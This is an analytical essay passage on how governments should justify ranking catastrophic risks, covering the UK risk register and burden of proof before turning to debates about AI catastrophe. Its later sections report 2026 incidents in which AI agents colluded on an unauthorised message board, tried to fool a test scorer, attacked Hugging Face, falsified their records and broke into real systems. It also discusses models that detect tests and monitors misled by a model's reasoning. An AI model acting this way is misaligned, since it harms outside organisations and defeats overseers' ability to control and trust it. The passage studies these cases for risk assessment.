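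They support the second reason partly with a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. But everyone in that model has the same goal and can recognise a better answer when someone else finds it. With speculative dangers, people disagree about the goal and may never learn whose answer was better.

The third reason has some historical support. Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping measures. But famines are visible, and voters can punish a government that lets one happen. Governments win few votes for averting a disaster that voters never see. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on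 preparation. People can also be too cautious, as some critics say they are about nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

Assemblies are therefore probably better at deciding which harms matter most than at estimating probabilities. Cremer and Kemp suggest studying the likelihood of catastrophes separately from the ethics of what would be lost. They also want researchers to replace personal judgment with a procedure that others could repeat and check.

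### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK Government already publishes a ranking of dangers, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). Published on 14 July, it is the public version of a classified assessment and covers 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. According to Defence Online (2026), seven are new, and a minister presented the update to Parliament with an annual statement on resilience.

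The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) sets out the method in detail. A risk qualifies if it would have a substantial effect on the country's safety, security or critical systems. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after discarding highly unlikely ones. They then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or the next two for deliberate attacks, because attackers can change their plans quickly.

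They score the harm in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment, and combine the scores into one figure. The table shows the likelihood scale, which is the same in both editions, and two of the 2025 edition's scales for harm.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
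| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the scores. Each score also has a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it.

Several of the dangers have never happened, including a nuclear "miscalculation" between other countries and "disease X", a pandemic from a germ that nobody has yet identified. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the likelihood of disease X at 5 to 25 percent and its impact at the maximum, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. Laplace's rule gave a new pandemic a 5 percent chance each year, or about 23 percent over five years. That is near the top of the government's range, although not every pandemic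 would be as bad as the government's scenario.

The guide also explains why some scores changed. The failure of water supplies now has the highest impact score, because further analysis showed that it would disrupt essential services much more than officials had thought. Readers can see what the government learned and dispute it.

The government chooses a range of risks to represent the rest, and prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. It can therefore defend its list without explaining why it left out each of the endless alternatives.

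But the scales are too coarse for the most extreme dangers. Over five years, the dam burst, wheat disease and laboratory escape from the earlier comparison all have probabilities below 0.2 percent, so each would score 1 for likelihood and, if the victims were in the UK, 5 for deaths. A planner who saw only the scores could not tell them apart, although the laboratory's expected death toll is 25 times the dam's.

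The scores also leave out the cost of reducing each risk, so they can't justify a budget by themselves. Slow-moving problems, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, need a different method, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them separately.

Publishing a danger also does not ensure that a country is ready for it. Earlier editions ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks, but until 2023 the scenario assumed an illness like influenza. The 2025 edition says that Britain was not as prepared for Covid-19 as it should have been. Because the influenza assumption was public, outsiders could have questioned it before 2020, but publication helps only if someone raises such questions and the government listens.

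### Objections to demanding reasons

A ministry can justify putting epidemics first without examining every other danger anyone could imagine. It can compare epidemics with the leading rivals, such as floods and power cuts, and let anyone propose another danger if they can supply a mechanism or some evidence. Similarly, an employer who hires one of five shortlisted candidates owes an explanation to the other four, but not to the millions who never applied. This answers the objection that the ministry would need a reason for neglecting every imaginable danger, which would be impossible.

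Another objection is that experts often know more than they can put into words. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant couldn't explain the decision and attributed it to a sixth sense. Klein questioned him and found that the room had been too hot and the fire too quiet for a small kitchen fire, because the fire was in the basement. If the lieutenant had needed to justify the order before giving it, his crew might have died.

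Firefighters develop this kind of judgment by attending many fires and quickly seeing what happens. Nobody has had such practice with engineered epidemics or nuclear wars, so a hunch about them deserves less trust. A ministry also has months rather than seconds to decide, so its experts can at least say how confident they are, what would change their minds and who pays them. If several experts give their estimates before hearing one another's, the public can also see how far they disagree.

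Publicity can be dangerous. In 2011 two research teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board at first asked them to leave key details out of their papers, then changed its advice, and both teams published in 2012. Whether or not those details should have been published, the public did not need to know which mutations the teams had made to debate whether such research should continue. The British government similarly withholds details about its most sensitive risks by grouping them together and publishing only their average score.

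Governments also keep secrets for less pressing reasons. Scottish Government officials withheld part of a risk register because publishing it would discourage civil servants from giving frank advice, though they had to weigh this against the public interest (*Risk Register Information*). Such secrecy can protect honest criticism, but it can also hide weak evidence or even prolong a false alarm. Secret photographs from spy planes gave President Dwight Eisenhower reason to doubt the "missile gap", but he could not publish them without revealing the flights. When evidence has to stay secret, people outside the department should still be able to examine it. The British government, for example, has brought in external experts to challenge its classified assessments.

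The demand for reasons can also become an excuse for doing nothing. If a government must prove a danger before acting, anyone who profits from delay only has to keep the danger in doubt. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar note that companies and others have manufactured uncertainty to delay action on health and the environment.

The demand for justification should apply equally to people who dismiss a danger. Pinker sets a priority when he puts climate change above hostile AI, just as his opponents do when they reverse the order. Sceptics, like people who give warnings, owe more justification the more power they have. A private person can dismiss the danger from asteroids without explaining why, but a minister who closes an asteroid survey owes the public reasons because the decision imposes a risk on everyone.

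### How much evidence to require

In a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be much more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

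Three years later, Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 percent.

The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis, and Douglas showed that it arises long before the final report. In her main example, pathologists examined liver slides from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Experts disagreed about the same slides because some growths were hard to classify. Counting every doubtful growth as a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. Any probability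 calculated from those counts therefore depends partly on how the pathologists chose to classify the doubtful growths.

In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas argues that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but may not replace evidence. A pathologist may count doubtful growths as cancerous because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm, but may not count a healthy liver as diseased in order to get dioxin banned. Douglas's argument also limits Cremer and Kemp's plan to separate the study of risks from ethics. Scientists can't fully separate the two, so they should publish how they handled the doubtful cases.

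The same reasoning shows who should have the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence remains inconclusive. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *F* the cost of a false positive and *N* the cost of a false negative. Acting has the lower expected cost if

*p* × *N* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *N*).

Suppose a government is considering whether to ban a pesticide.

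| Cost of banning it if it is harmless (*F*) | Cost of allowing it if it is harmful (*N*) | Ban it if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £990 million | 1% |
| £100 million | £900 million | 10% |
| £500 million | £500 million | 50% |

If the probability of harm is currently 5 percent, the government should ban the pesticide in the first case unless the manufacturer provides evidence that lowers it below 1 percent. In the other two cases, the government should allow the pesticide unless critics provide evidence that raises the probability enough to justify a ban.

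Neither side has to prove its case with certainty. Suppose that both can use the earlier drug test, which catches 70 percent of toxic substances and clears 90 percent of safe ones, and that errors in repeated tests are independent. One clear result lowers the probability of toxicity to about 1.7 percent and a second to about 0.6 percent, so the manufacturer needs two in the first case. One bad result raises the probability to about 27 percent, enough for a ban in the second case. In the third case, critics would need two bad results, which would raise it to about 72 percent.

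The manufacturer should often pay for safety tests, whichever side has the burden of proof, because it usually knows the product best and profits from it. In the beef hormones case, the EU had to defend its ban while the United States and Canada kept their own material on one hormone confidential. But expensive tests can harm competition. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar cite cases in which companies appealed to precaution to get rid of rivals who could not afford to prove their products were safe.

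The formula works only if people count both harms honestly. President Bush's argument for invading Iraq left out the harm of a needless war, which made *F* look close to zero, so that very little evidence seemed to be required. How to compare deaths in a war with the risk of an attack is a question of values, so weapons experts have no special authority to answer it. That is a good reason to publish the estimated harms as well as the probability.

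### What a public justification would contain

Suppose a ministry decides to spend money on the invented wheat disease before the dam and the laboratory. It could publish a justification like this:

1. The mechanism: a fungus carried by the wind could infect the variety of wheat that most farmers grow and destroy a harvest within one season.
2. The evidence: the fungus killed that variety in greenhouse trials and has caused small outbreaks abroad. The ministry estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a famine in the next fifty years, but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.
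3. The rivals: £1 million would save an expected 4 lives from the wheat disease, 2.5 from a laboratory escape and 1 from a dam burst.
4. The cost: taxpayers would pay £5 million, and some farmers would have to plant a resistant variety that yields less grain.
5. What would change the ranking: the laboratory would come first if the chance of an escape were above about 1 in 62,500, and the wheat disease would drop if the fungus failed to spread in field trials.

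A farmer who objects to planting the resistant variety can now say which part of the ministry's justification is wrong. For example, the yield may fall further than the ministry expects, or the greenhouse may have been damper than any field. The farmer doesn't have to prove that the disease is impossible, and the ministry has to do more than reply that it might happen.

The fifth item also shows how weak this ranking is, because the ministry's estimate for the laboratory is so uncertain that the true figure could easily be above 1 in 62,500. In an honest justification, the ministry would admit this and say when it planned to inspect the laboratory and publish a new estimate.

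## Artificial intelligence as a test case

Critics raised all three objections in the dispute over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They said that nothing of the kind had ever happened, that the fear was a new version of Pascal's Wager, and that it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. In 2026, AI systems did some of what people had warned about, so we can check how far each objection still applies.

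The main fear is that people will lose control of a very capable AI system whose goals conflict with human survival. Writers on the subject often have in mind a superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His argument is about timing. If people ever settle on Mars, they will have many years to notice that it is filling up. The comparison works only if a dangerous AI would give them as much notice.

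### The Noema essay and its checkpoints

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers responded that July with *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, in the magazine Noema. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could conceivably wipe out humanity, but consider it extremely unlikely and, for now, "purely hypothetical".

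One argument starts from the ways one species has driven another to extinction in the past: competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. On this view, none of these applies to AI at present. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. It can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build.

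For that to change, the world would have to pass several "checkpoints". These include a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories; AI control over weapons of mass destruction; and any expansion of AI's infrastructure. Richards and colleagues regard each as a warning that the risk has become more pressing, and as a chance for people to step in. This is a much better argument than "it has never happened", because they name signs that should come before the disaster and that anyone can look for.

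They also compare the warnings to Pascal's Wager and ask why researchers who really accepted such reasoning would not stop all AI research or bomb the data centres. They add that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable and other problems are more urgent. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because scientists can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often asteroids strike but have no such record for superintelligence.

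Finally, they argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They think that putting extinction first may hamper work on surveillance, biased software and lost jobs, but that work on those problems does not make extinction harder to prevent. They object to ranking extinction with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, though they do not want all research on it to stop.

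### Bengio's replies

Three of the four Noema authors worked at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. So did Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, who had reached the opposite conclusion. He replies to each of these points in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

He says nobody knows when AI will match human experts, while laws and treaties can take decades. Most AI researchers, himself included, had not expected anything as capable as ChatGPT for decades. Someone who waits for the equivalent of the first Mars landing may therefore have too little time left.

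Bengio answers the Pascal's Wager objection by saying that the probabilities are not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. Pinker's complaint that such numbers only reflect how confident people feel applies here, and Bengio partly agrees, saying the survey alone is not enough to drive policy. But his reply to the objection does not need a precise figure. If the researchers' estimate were a thousand times too high, the chance would still be 1 in 20,000, vastly more than the 1 in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gives the mugger.

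Bengio also argues that the stakes are so high that even a low probability deserves attention. That argument alone would apply to any invented catastrophe, but he adds a mechanism. He argues that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not finish the job once off, and that some people might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself.

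The philosopher Huw Price defends a similar position in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title is his slogan for the rule that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He applies this rule to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk, and concludes that people who dismiss the danger carry the heavier burden of proof.

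As with the pesticide ban, though, the threshold for acting also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Banning a technology that might cure diseases could also lead to many deaths, and Price says little about that possibility.

### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Bengio answers the charge of distraction by arguing that nobody asks campaigners to keep quiet about climate change because it might harm the discussion of child labour. This analogy doesn't establish whether discussing some AI risks distracts from others, a question other researchers have examined more closely.

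Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the objection from newspaper articles, interviews and blogs, including one by Thorstad, the critic of longtermism:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.
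2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

They find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the increase and the alarm. Executives in the oil and tobacco industries also dominated policy debates, and they usually played risks down. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on fake images and similar problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

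The second premise is doubtful because attention to one danger can draw attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues grant that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from a system's training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They also rely on a few examples, and one of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Experimental evidence is less open to the charge that its cases were selected to fit the conclusion.

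*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's benefits or its present harms, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

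Everyone then rated various harms. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group, and covers only present harms, such as bias and misinformation. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after correcting for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating of AI's present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted probability |
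|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the warnings distracted people, these ratings should have fallen. Only one did, by 0.42 points, and the drop did not recur in the third experiment. The headlines raised the first group's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale, and the increase was almost the same in the third experiment. People in that experiment also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

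This is evidence against the idea that worry is a fixed quantity, at least among members of the public who have just read five headlines. Pinker's essay cited no such experiment. But Hoes and Gilardi did not measure what legislators vote for or what foundations fund, which also concerned Richards and colleagues. The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper therefore claims more than their experiments can support.

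### Whether people would stop at a checkpoint

Swoboda and colleagues also put the argument about checkpoints into premises:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving it access to weapons, and losing the ability to switch it off.
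3. At each checkpoint, people can intervene.
4. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

They think most of these checkpoints would come too late. A superintelligence might earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

This reply depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. If a superintelligence is far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning, it can get past almost any obstacle that people control. Richards and colleagues could answer that no such system may ever exist, or that weaker systems will exist for years beforehand and give people time to learn. The usefulness of the later checkpoints therefore depends on how suddenly AI's abilities grow.

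Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, since people can't lose control of a system they never build. But people would have to recognise that a system would be dangerous before they built it, and then agree not to build it. New abilities have sometimes surprised developers, who understand little about how their systems work inside. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute called for its six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined.

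The argument's conclusion is only that people *can* prevent the catastrophe, not that they will. Richards and colleagues counted any expansion of AI's infrastructure as a checkpoint under human control, and companies have since chosen to expand it, announcing hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments then have to decide how much evidence to wait for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

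Better testing would ease the dilemma, but Bengio and colleagues report that testing has become less reliable. AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a model may behave well only during tests. Suppose a test of AI models is as reliable as the dam inspection, which caught 90 percent of flaws and could lower a credence from 50 percent to about 9.5 percent. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and then pass it, the test catches only 45 percent of them, and a clean result lowers the same 50 percent credence only to about 37 percent.

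In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models without waiting for proof of danger, because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Companies can also make "if-then" commitments, in which they say beforehand what they will do if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Such a commitment requires little of a company if the ability never appears. Most of these commitments are still voluntary.

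When the review came out in February, Bengio told the news site Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The site's piece *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) lists early signs of deception and cheating among these concerns. Much more serious cases followed in the summer.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. To pass, each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of secret data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.

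METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had set up or joined an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the account of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

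METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read, and relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The exact counts may change, but the messages and the break-in are not in doubt.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The company later found a fourth case. In all four, the model was told that it had no internet access, but the exercise was misconfigured and the connection was open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 computer systems installed it.

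Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, which had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model then mentioned possible harm more often in its reasoning, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic names two faults, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

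The company found no sign that the models had coordinated, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. A search of 481 million records found no other case as serious, although many of those records came from work that gave a model no chance to break into anything.

### Which claims the break-ins support

Two years earlier, Bengio had described how such behaviour might arise. An AI that can easily reach its goal within the rules it is given causes no problems, but when the goal is hard to reach, a system that keeps searching for a solution is likely to find one that breaks the spirit of the rules. The agents at OpenAI behaved much like this, since those that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. Observed cases therefore now support the claim that AI agents would exceed their limits in pursuit of a task.

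The break-ins also weaken the Noema essay's claim that people will know in advance when the danger is becoming more credible. Anthropic's tests before release had given no sign of misbehaviour this serious. One of its incidents happened in January, and nobody noticed it until August.

But the agents did not pass the physical checkpoints in the essay. They ran on computers that people supplied and maintained, in an economy that people still operate. No AI system has taken lasting control of a large part of anyone's infrastructure, and none has caused deaths on anything like the scale described in the 2023 statement.

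Sceptics doubt that the incidents reveal much about AI. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, who had called the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story", draws the same lesson from Anthropic's cases in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, arguing that the security practices of the past thirty years still determine the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes analysts who suspect marketing and point out that the models would not have hacked anybody without a prompt. Pinker's September letter to Alexander shows that he still dismisses most of the doom scenarios.

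Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. An open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 kept attacking them despite strong signs that they were real. The prompts told the agents to break into a practice target, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The sceptics' point is stronger against predictions of a takeover, because a break-in need not lead to anything worse if ordinary security can contain such agents.

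Others have become more worried. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take over. He fears that training rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they may learn to game the grading. The attempts to fool OpenAI's scorer are good evidence for that mechanism but much weaker evidence for a takeover.

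### Updating one step at a time

Suppose the route from today's agents to extinction has four steps:

1. Agents exceed the limits people set, in order to complete a task.
2. They do this in ways that people can't detect and stop in time.
3. They gain lasting control of enough money, machines or weapons to overpower people.
4. Humanity dies out as a result.

The table gives invented credences for a sceptic and a worried observer. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The incidents of 2026 raise the first figure to 100 percent for both of them, and we leave the others unchanged for now.

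| Step | Sceptic before | Sceptic after | Worried observer before | Worried observer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exceeding limits | 20% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2. Escaping detection or control | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 3. Lasting large-scale control | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 4. Extinction | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| All four | 0.01% | 0.05% | 9% | 10% |

After the incidents, the sceptic's credence in the whole chain is five times as high, while the worried observer, who already expected the first step, hardly changes their estimate. Their answers differed by a factor of 900 before the incidents and by a factor of 200 afterwards. "It has never happened" was once true of every step but is no longer true of the first, so their remaining disagreement is about the other three.

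The incidents are also some evidence about the second step. Hundreds of agents coordinated without permission, some falsified their records, and Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning misled it. But both companies did discover the break-ins, and Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. If all this is twice as likely when the second step is true as when it is false, the sceptic's 10 percent should rise to about 18 percent, and the credence in all four steps to about 0.09 percent. Someone more impressed by the monitors might reasonably think the evidence equally likely either way and leave both figures unchanged.

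There is no comparable evidence for the third and fourth steps. The fact that neither has happened offers little reassurance, because today's agents may be too weak to attempt them, and the lack of incidents so far is poor evidence about agents that nobody has built yet. Researchers can still test the third step without waiting for a disaster. For example, they can measure whether agents in a sealed network can keep themselves running after people try to remove them, or track how much of the work of making chips and electricity still requires people.
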